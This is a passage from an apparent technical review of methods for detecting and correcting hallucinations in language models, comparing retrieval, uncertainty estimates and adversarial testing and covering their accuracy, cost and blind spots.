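A small network compares the claim with the documents to estimate the probability that the claim is faithful to them. This probability is used to weight two estimates of whether the claim is true, one assuming it is faithful and the other assuming it is not. For long answers, these estimates come from the probability of the claim's words with and without the documents in the prompt, respectively. Suppose a claim is 10% likely to be faithful, and would be true with probability 0.8 if it were. If the estimate from the model's memory is 0.9, the total probability that the claim is true is 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.89. If that estimate is 0.3, the total is 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.35.

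On short answers, FRANQ beat the best competing method only slightly, by 0.002 to 0.022 in average precision at finding errors, averaged over four question sets. Its own scores ranged from 0.50 to 0.71 depending on the model. On long answers, a version of FRANQ was usually best, but which version varied. The method added about 1.7 seconds to an answer that took 2.2 seconds to generate.

Fadeeva and colleagues also had GPT-4o insert subtle errors into half of the passages. FRANQ still did well, but only after they changed it to assess faithful claims using the model's memory instead of the documents. A developer would need some reason to distrust the documents before making that change.

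### Disturbing a chain of searches

When a model searches in several rounds, an unlucky query early on can determine everything that follows. Repeating only the last step would miss this. Soudani, Zamani and Hasibi (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning*, test whether an answer survives changes along the way. Their method, R2C, first lets the system answer normally. It then makes up to ten further attempts, each with one randomly chosen disturbance:

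- It rephrases a search query, which may bring up different documents.
- It has the model treat the information found so far as unhelpful and search again.
- It has the model check the final answer against the question and the documents, and continue searching if the answer fails.

The confidence is the share of these attempts that reach the original answer. If seven of ten do, it is 0.7.

R2C had an average AUROC of 0.82 across five search systems and three question sets, compared with 0.77 for P(True) and 0.58 for semantic entropy. It examined about 25 different documents per question, while the competing methods examined at most 16. When the systems used R2C to decide whether to answer or decline, 80% of their decisions were right, compared with 75% for the next best method.

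Each attempt can require several searches and model calls, so R2C takes much more computation than reading word probabilities. But R2C needed only about three attempts to match what similar methods achieved with ten. The experiments used small models that answered at most 42% of the questions in any set correctly, and stronger models may make fewer of the errors R2C can find.

### Searching only when the model is unsure

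A system can also use uncertainty estimates to decide whether to search. FLARE, a method from 2023, has the model draft its next sentence and checks the probability of each token. If every probability is above a threshold, the system keeps the sentence. Otherwise, it searches for information related to the draft and has the model rewrite the sentence. For example, the model might write that a chemist won a medal in 1962. If "1962" has a probability of 0.2 and the threshold is 0.5, the system looks up the medal.

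*Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a trade-off in how much to draft before searching. A single sentence shows exactly which words are doubtful, while a complete draft contains more material that could help the search but also more unsupported assumptions.

Later methods use other signals to trigger retrieval. According to *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), DRAGIN combines token probabilities with attention, SeaKR reads the model's internal activity, and Self-RAG trains the model to write a special marker when it needs a search. Search-R1, which *Deep Research* (2025) also covers, uses reinforcement learning to teach a model when to search and what to search for.

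The R2C experiments of Soudani and colleagues include a comparison of such systems, averaged over three question sets.

| System | When it searches | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | Never | 14.1% |
| Basic RAG | Once, before answering | 17.7% |
| DRAGIN | When token probabilities and attention suggest a need | 18.8% |
| FLARE | When a drafted sentence contains an unlikely token | 21.7% |
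| IRCoT | After each reasoning step | 22.4% |
| Search-R1 | When the trained model chooses to | 33.0% |

FLARE did better than searching once and nearly as well as searching after every step. Most of its advantage over basic RAG came from questions that combine several facts. On the simpler questions in PopQA, it was only 1.4 points ahead.

The table doesn't show how many searches each system made, so we can't tell whether FLARE saved any. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* argues that a fair comparison must use the same documents, score the search and the answer separately, and count calls to both the search engine and the model. Counting model calls matters because a trigger that avoids one search by generating ten answers may save nothing overall.

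A better trigger for retrieval may also redistribute searches instead of reducing them. The method in *Search When Needed, Proceed When Reliable* (2026) searched less often than HiPRAG, an earlier trained system, when uncertainty was low. It made fewer searches on single-step questions but more on multi-step questions.

Commercial models can already avoid many unnecessary searches. Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026), in *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, gave five of them 200 common-knowledge questions and 200 questions about news from after their training. The models answered the common-knowledge questions almost perfectly from memory. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched on only two of those questions, but on at least 90% of the news questions. With search available, each got 83% of the news questions right, compared with 37% and 24% without it.

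Mistral Small searched on only 39 of the news questions (20%) and answered 38 of them correctly. It declined to answer most of the other news questions instead of searching, so it seems to have detected many gaps in its knowledge without using the tool that could fill them.

The two better models succeeded partly because of how the questions were worded. More than half of the news questions contained a year or a word such as "recent", compared with almost none of the common-knowledge questions. Both models scored about 0.84 on news questions with such cues and 0.58 on those without, on a scale from −1 to 1 that rewards successful searches and penalizes missed ones. A user who asks about a recent event without mentioning the date is therefore more likely to get an answer from the model's memory.

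### Errors that never trigger a search

A confident error doesn't trigger a search, even if the first result would correct it. If a model gives "Chicago" a high probability as Barack Obama's birthplace, FLARE keeps the sentence without searching, because it searches only when a probability falls below a set threshold. A lower threshold would mean fewer searches but more missed errors, and one high enough to catch every confident error would mean searching almost every time.

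Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 200 wrong, and its uncertainty estimates are high for 150 of the wrong answers and 150 of the right ones. A system that searches only when uncertainty is high would run 300 searches instead of 1,000. If every search produced a right answer, accuracy would rise from 80% to 95%. The other 50 errors would remain however good the search engine was, because the system would not run a search for them.

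Retrieved documents can lower a model's uncertainty without supplying the answer, so a system that searches until the model is confident may stop too early, after one misleading passage. The system would avoid some of these errors if it first checked whether the passages contained enough information to answer the question.

Some triggers don't rely on one model's confidence. According to *Deep Research*, Rowen compares answers across several models and languages, and searches when they disagree. This can catch an error that only one of the models makes, but it takes more model calls. Another trigger searches whenever a question concerns an obscure subject. It would miss the error about Obama, because he is well known. A developer can also search on a random sample of confident answers, which would at least give an estimate of how many errors the trigger misses.

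## Which errors each approach catches

A detector that catches two thirds of all errors may catch nearly every error of one kind and very few of another. In October 2026, Kim and colleagues tested 14 methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations and reported the results separately for wording-dependent errors, persistent errors, and questions on which the model at some point expressed doubt.

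### Fourteen methods, three kinds of wrong answer

Two open-weight models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, answered short factual questions from TriviaQA and SimpleQA without documents. The methods under test received only the original question, not the labels or the rewordings used to sort the wrong answers. The researchers asked the methods' developers to run the experiments, so poor results are unlikely to come from faulty reimplementations.

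They labeled the answers twice, first with instructions that asked only for an answer, then with an extra instruction inviting the model to say "I don't know". With the invitation, only 4% of wrong answers still counted as persistent errors, while expressed uncertainty rose from 2% to 32%. A user would see less doubt than the 32% suggests, because a single "I don't know" among all the variants is enough for the expressed uncertainty label.

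The table covers the seven methods that rely on uncertainty estimates. "Corrected" means the share of flagged errors that a method turned into right answers.

| Kind of wrong answer | Missed, no invitation | Missed, with invitation | Corrected, no invitation | Corrected, with invitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording-dependent error | 35.6% | 35.9% | 29.5% | 30.4% |
| Persistent error | 34.2% | 50.4% | 3.9% | 2.2% |
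| Expressed uncertainty | 22.9% | 30.8% | 0.0% | 0.4% |

Inviting the model to decline affected only the labels, so the detectors did not get worse at their task. The persistent errors are those a model asserts even when it may decline, and they offer a detector few signals to use. They are also rare, and the methods differed greatly, with a standard deviation of 33.5 points around the 50.4% miss rate.

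Whether an error was wording-dependent or persistent affected correction far more than detection. With the second set of labels, the correcting methods failed to flag 28% of wording-dependent errors and 41% of persistent ones. Given those miss rates, they would correct about 22 of every 100 wording-dependent errors and 1 of every 100 persistent ones. Some of the 22 corrections may come just from giving the model another attempt.

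Only methods that add outside knowledge corrected a substantial share of persistent errors, about 20%. That is low for an approach that should supply missing facts, but it is a poor guide to what a search engine could do, because none of the three methods in this group is an ordinary web search. One transfers retrieved knowledge from a large model to a small one, and the other two come from research on editing the facts stored in a model and on answers that ignore part of a request. These methods also flagged all three kinds of wrong answer at similar rates, so some effort went to errors that a rewording might have fixed.

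Kim and colleagues also compared three sources of uncertainty estimates. The model's stated doubt was the best signal for expressed uncertainty but the worst for persistent errors, because a confident answer contains no stated doubt. Comparing sampled answers corrected more wording-dependent errors than either of the other two methods. The model's internal activity was the best signal for detecting persistent errors.

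*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) supports the last result. For answers to which models gave an average probability of at least 0.95, agreement among ten samples separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.535 for Mistral-7B and 0.516 for Qwen-8B. The entropy of the last layer's predictions did better, at 0.686 and 0.732, but still missed many errors.

### How far the results reach

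Both models are small and every question has one short answer, so the results may not carry over to long answers, retrieved documents or models that reason first. The groups of methods are also small, so a single unusual method could change a group's result. Two methods use stated doubt, three use sampled answers and four use internal activity, but the last group includes one method from each of the other two.

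One could also object that persistent errors resist correction by definition. Kim and colleagues reply that the methods never received the rewordings, and that the gap also appears in methods that use no rewording. This rules out a leak from the labels, but persistent errors may still concern more obscure facts, which would be harder for any method.

Another way of sorting errors also suggests that different detectors catch different kinds. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (Tong, Bai and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four cases: the model lacks the answer, has learned a wrong one, has the right one but follows a distracting detail in the question, or wavers between answers. In one example, a model had to choose between Eric Clapton and Rod Stewart. The question mentioned Warner Bros. Records, which fits both, and ruled out anyone who had played with the All-Stars, which excludes Clapton. The model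 still chose Clapton, possibly because it had learned a stronger link between him and the label.

One detector removes the most influential phrase and measures how the model's preference changes. If the phrase was a distraction, the right answer often emerges. On questions about scientists for which the model demonstrably had the facts, this detector had an AUROC of 0.910, compared with 0.593 for SelfCheckGPT and 0.518 for semantic entropy. On mathematics problems, SelfCheckGPT did better, with 0.790 compared with 0.747 for the phrase detector. The phrase detector needs access to the model's internals and a rival answer for comparison, so it is better suited to research than to most products.

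### Seven cases

The next table compares the three approaches on seven common causes of error. It uses words instead of scores because scores from different tests are not comparable. *Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026) shows that the same prediction about which words of an answer are wrong can score from 0.27 to 1.00, depending on the unit of annotation and the scoring rule.

Verdicts marked "M" rest on measurements of a similar case, often with few models, and those marked "R" rest on reasoning.

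| Cause of error | Retrieval | Uncertainty estimates | Adversarial prompting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed fact, such as a club's new coach | Strong if the search returns a current page (M) | Weak, unless a probe has learned to spot changed facts (M) | Limited: a test can show that a model is out of date, but not which fact will change next (R) |
| Half-remembered niche fact, such as a little-known person's birthday | Strong if a page about it exists (M) | Good: the answers vary (M) | Limited: no test can cover every niche fact (R) |
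| Widely repeated falsehood, such as the room 404 myth | Mixed: a search can find a correction or more copies (M) | Weak: the model repeats the falsehood confidently (M) | Good for falsehoods already on a list (M) |
| Misread source | More documents don't help, but checking the answer against the source does (M) | Uneven: results depend on the signal and the model (M) | Good: rewording the question exposes misreadings (M) |
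| False source | Harmful: the model may drop a right answer (M) | Weak: the wrong answers sound more certain (M) | Good: developers can plant false passages in a test (M) |
| False premise | Mixed: the search may return pages that match the premise (M) | Weak: every repeat may accept the premise (R) | Strong: tests can target this fault directly (M) |
| Wording slip | Often unnecessary, and the wording also affects the search (M) | Good if the system rewords the question (M) | Strong: a search can find harmful wordings (M) |

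*Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) tested six open-weight models with questions about posts and ownership that change over time. Asked who coaches the football club PSG in 2026, Llama 2 named Thomas Tuchel instead of Luis Enrique. Existing scores based on correctness, uncertainty or consistency performed close to chance at identifying facts that had changed since training, with AUROCs of 0.49 to 0.56. A probe trained to identify such facts reached 0.80 to 0.93.

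In a simulation in which a system could check only 20% of the facts, that probe found 63% of the outdated ones, and the entropy of the answer's first token found 45%. Checking at random would find about 20%, so entropy is still useful here. The check needs a current source, since outdated documents can override a model's correct answers, a problem *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026) addresses.

Retrieval and uncertainty estimates both work well on niche facts. Web search halved Claude Opus 4.5's hallucination rate on HalluHard, which includes many little-cited papers. A model that is guessing tends to give inconsistent answers, which uncertainty estimates can detect. When Ganesh and colleagues changed only the order of the options in a set of medical questions, Llama-2-13B-Chat changed its answer to about 60% of them.

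Widely repeated falsehoods are much harder to detect from uncertainty than errors on ordinary trivia. Li and colleagues ran the same detectors on trivia questions and on the common misconceptions in TruthfulQA. With Llama-3.2-3B, five scores based on sampled answers or word probabilities had AUROCs of 0.81 to 0.85 on the trivia but only 0.51 to 0.66 on the misconceptions. The AUROCs of three probes fell less, from 0.83–0.86 to about 0.75. The probes were trained on other questions from the same sets, which may explain part of their lead, and the misconception figures come from only 154 answers.

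A search can correct such falsehoods, but it can also introduce errors. In *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026), retrieving documents made models much better at rejecting false claims but also too skeptical of true ones. Accuracy stayed low in languages with little text on the web, such as Igbo. Models can also mistake copies of a myth for evidence. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) found that models prefer several paraphrases of one piece of evidence to independent sources, though less so when the documents openly contradict each other. A developer could therefore have the system search for dissenting pages.

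Testing can catch falsehoods that somebody has already listed. *When Machines Get It Wrong* (2026) used 28 statements based on common myths about autism. Three chatbots gave wrong responses 44.8% of the time on average, compared with 36.2% for human participants. Such a test can't find a myth that its writers believe.

When a model misreads a source, sampling more answers helps little. On RAGTruth, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.51 to 0.61 across the four models in the comparison by Li and colleagues, while the best probe for each model reached 0.70 to 0.84. A judge that compares the answer with the source is a better choice, but according to *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025), the errors that judges most often miss are true details that aren't in the source. For example, a summary might name the asteroid Ryugu where the source says only "an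 asteroid". The judge probably accepts the name because it, too, learned that fact in training.

*Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (Yigit-Sert, 2026) tested how false sources affect answers to 100 TruthfulQA questions. When given three false passages, GPT-4o no longer correctly answered 57% of the questions it had got right without documents, and the figure for Llama-3.1-8B was 56%. With passages from Wikipedia, the rates were still 38% and 42%, probably because the automatic search returned incomplete or distracting text. The false content therefore accounts for roughly 15 to 19 percentage points. GPT-4o's wrong answers also sounded more certain after false passages than after Wikipedia ones, by 1.6 points on a hand-rated scale from 0 to 2.

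False premises cause trouble for search engines as well as models, because a search for similar text tends to find pages that match the premise. *FVA-RAG* (2025) describes a system that looks for evidence against the premise. It answered about 80% of questions correctly, 8 to 9 percentage points more than Self-RAG. Targeted tests, such as Omar and colleagues' use of invented laboratory tests, remain the most direct way to find the fault, but they need controls. In *IRB* (2026), Llama-4-Scout and DeepSeek-R1 seemed unusually good at spotting false premises only because they tended to flag one in any question.

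### What each approach costs

| Method | Extra work | Delay for the user | Access needed | Upkeep | When it works |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | One or more searches and a longer prompt | Moderate, and longer with several rounds | Text | Update documents and remove false ones | On each live answer |
| Check against the source | One judge call, or several for each claim | Moderate | Text and a source | Retest the judge on new subjects | On each live answer |
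| Word probabilities | Almost none | Almost none | Token probabilities | Reset the threshold for a new model or subject | On each live answer |
| Repeated answers | Often 5 to 20 more answers, plus comparisons | High, unless they run in parallel | Text | Reset the threshold | On each live answer |
| Probe | Almost none after training | Almost none | Internal activity | Retrain for a new model and often for a new subject | On each live answer |
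| Adversarial prompting | Up to hundreds of calls for each test question | None | Text, and sometimes token probabilities | Write new tests as models change | Before release |

The choice of approach often depends on how much access the user has to the model. *Low-Cost Black-Box Detection of LLM Hallucinations via Dynamical System Prediction* (2026) points out that many commercial interfaces provide token probabilities but not internal activity.

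Li and colleagues timed the detectors on batches of up to 100 answers from Llama-3.2-3B, using one graphics processor.

| Detector | Extra answers | Extra tokens per question | Time per batch | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0 | 0 | 4.5 seconds | 0.77 |
| Stated confidence | 1 short reply | 3 | 11 seconds | 0.58 |
| Model judges its own answer | 1 | 68 | 174 seconds | 0.75 |
| SelfCheckGPT, entailment version | 5 | 224 | 441 seconds | 0.77 |
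| Semantic entropy | 5 | 224 | 444 seconds | 0.64 |

On these four datasets, semantic entropy took about 100 times as long as perplexity and did worse. The datasets included mathematics and code, where answers are hard to group by meaning, and the comparison used five samples instead of the ten in Farquhar and colleagues' original test. The times would differ on other hardware. Still, perplexity is a sensible first choice for a developer who has the token probabilities, and a slower method is worth using only if it does better on the developer's own questions.

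Developers run adversarial prompts once per release, not every time a user asks a question. Testing 1,000 questions with 270 rewordings each takes at least 270,000 calls to the model. By comparison, a service that answers a million questions a day and samples ten more answers to each would need ten million extra calls a day. But testing before release can't flag a new error in a live conversation.

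### Why layers do not simply multiply

Since every method misses something, developers often combine several. Suppose detector A misses 30% of errors, detector B misses 40%, and the system raises an alarm if either one flags an answer. An error gets through only if both detectors miss it:

share missed by both = share missed by A × share of those that B also misses.

If detector A misses 30% of errors, detector B misses 40%, and they fail independently, then both miss 0.30 × 0.40 = 0.12, or 12%, of all errors. If B instead misses every error that A misses, the two together still miss 30%, the same as A alone.

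Most real pairs probably lie in between. If 20 of every 100 errors are confident falsehoods that neither detector can catch, and A misses 10 of the other 80 while B misses 20, their overall miss rates are still 30% and 40%. If they fail independently on those 80, both miss an average of 80 × (10/80) × (20/80) = 2.5. Adding the 20 gives a joint miss rate of 22.5%, nearly twice the 12% for fully independent detectors.

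*The Detectability Gap* (2026) provides evidence for such shared blind spots. It compared agreement between answers generated from different random seeds with a signal that follows how a single answer takes shape in a diffusion model, which refines a whole text in steps. Both signals were worse at detecting confidently repeated errors than other errors, even though the second uses no repeated answers. A judge model can likewise share a misconception with the model it checks.

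Combining signals helps more when they measure different things. On the mathematics problems in the study by Tong and colleagues, adding uncertainty estimates or internal signals to the phrase detector raised its AUROC from 0.747 to 0.821. The probe for changed facts may also work well in combination, because its scores correlated only weakly with those of an uncertainty probe (at most 0.20 in absolute value). When Elbadry and colleagues removed the main uncertainty and correctness signals from the model's activity, the probe's accuracy barely changed.

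Retrieved documents can make a model more certain without making it more accurate, as in the URAG experiments, so retrieval and uncertainty estimates are not independent. A developer should therefore measure what share of errors the uncertainty-based detector misses with retrieval switched on.

To save money, a system might run B only on answers that A has flagged, and raise an alarm only if B flags them too. It then catches only the errors that both detectors flag. If the detectors are independent, that is 0.70 × 0.60 = 42% of errors, so the system misses 58%, more than either detector alone. But it also raises fewer false alarms. If each detector wrongly flags 10% of correct answers, requiring both flags cuts this to 1%, while accepting either flag raises it to 19%.

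The only way to know the joint miss rate is to run both detectors on the same known errors and count those that neither flags. Adversarial tests can supply many errors quickly, but they overrepresent the faults the testers looked for. A random sample of live answers gives a better estimate but takes more work. If 5% of answers are wrong, people would have to grade about 4,000 answers to collect 200 errors.
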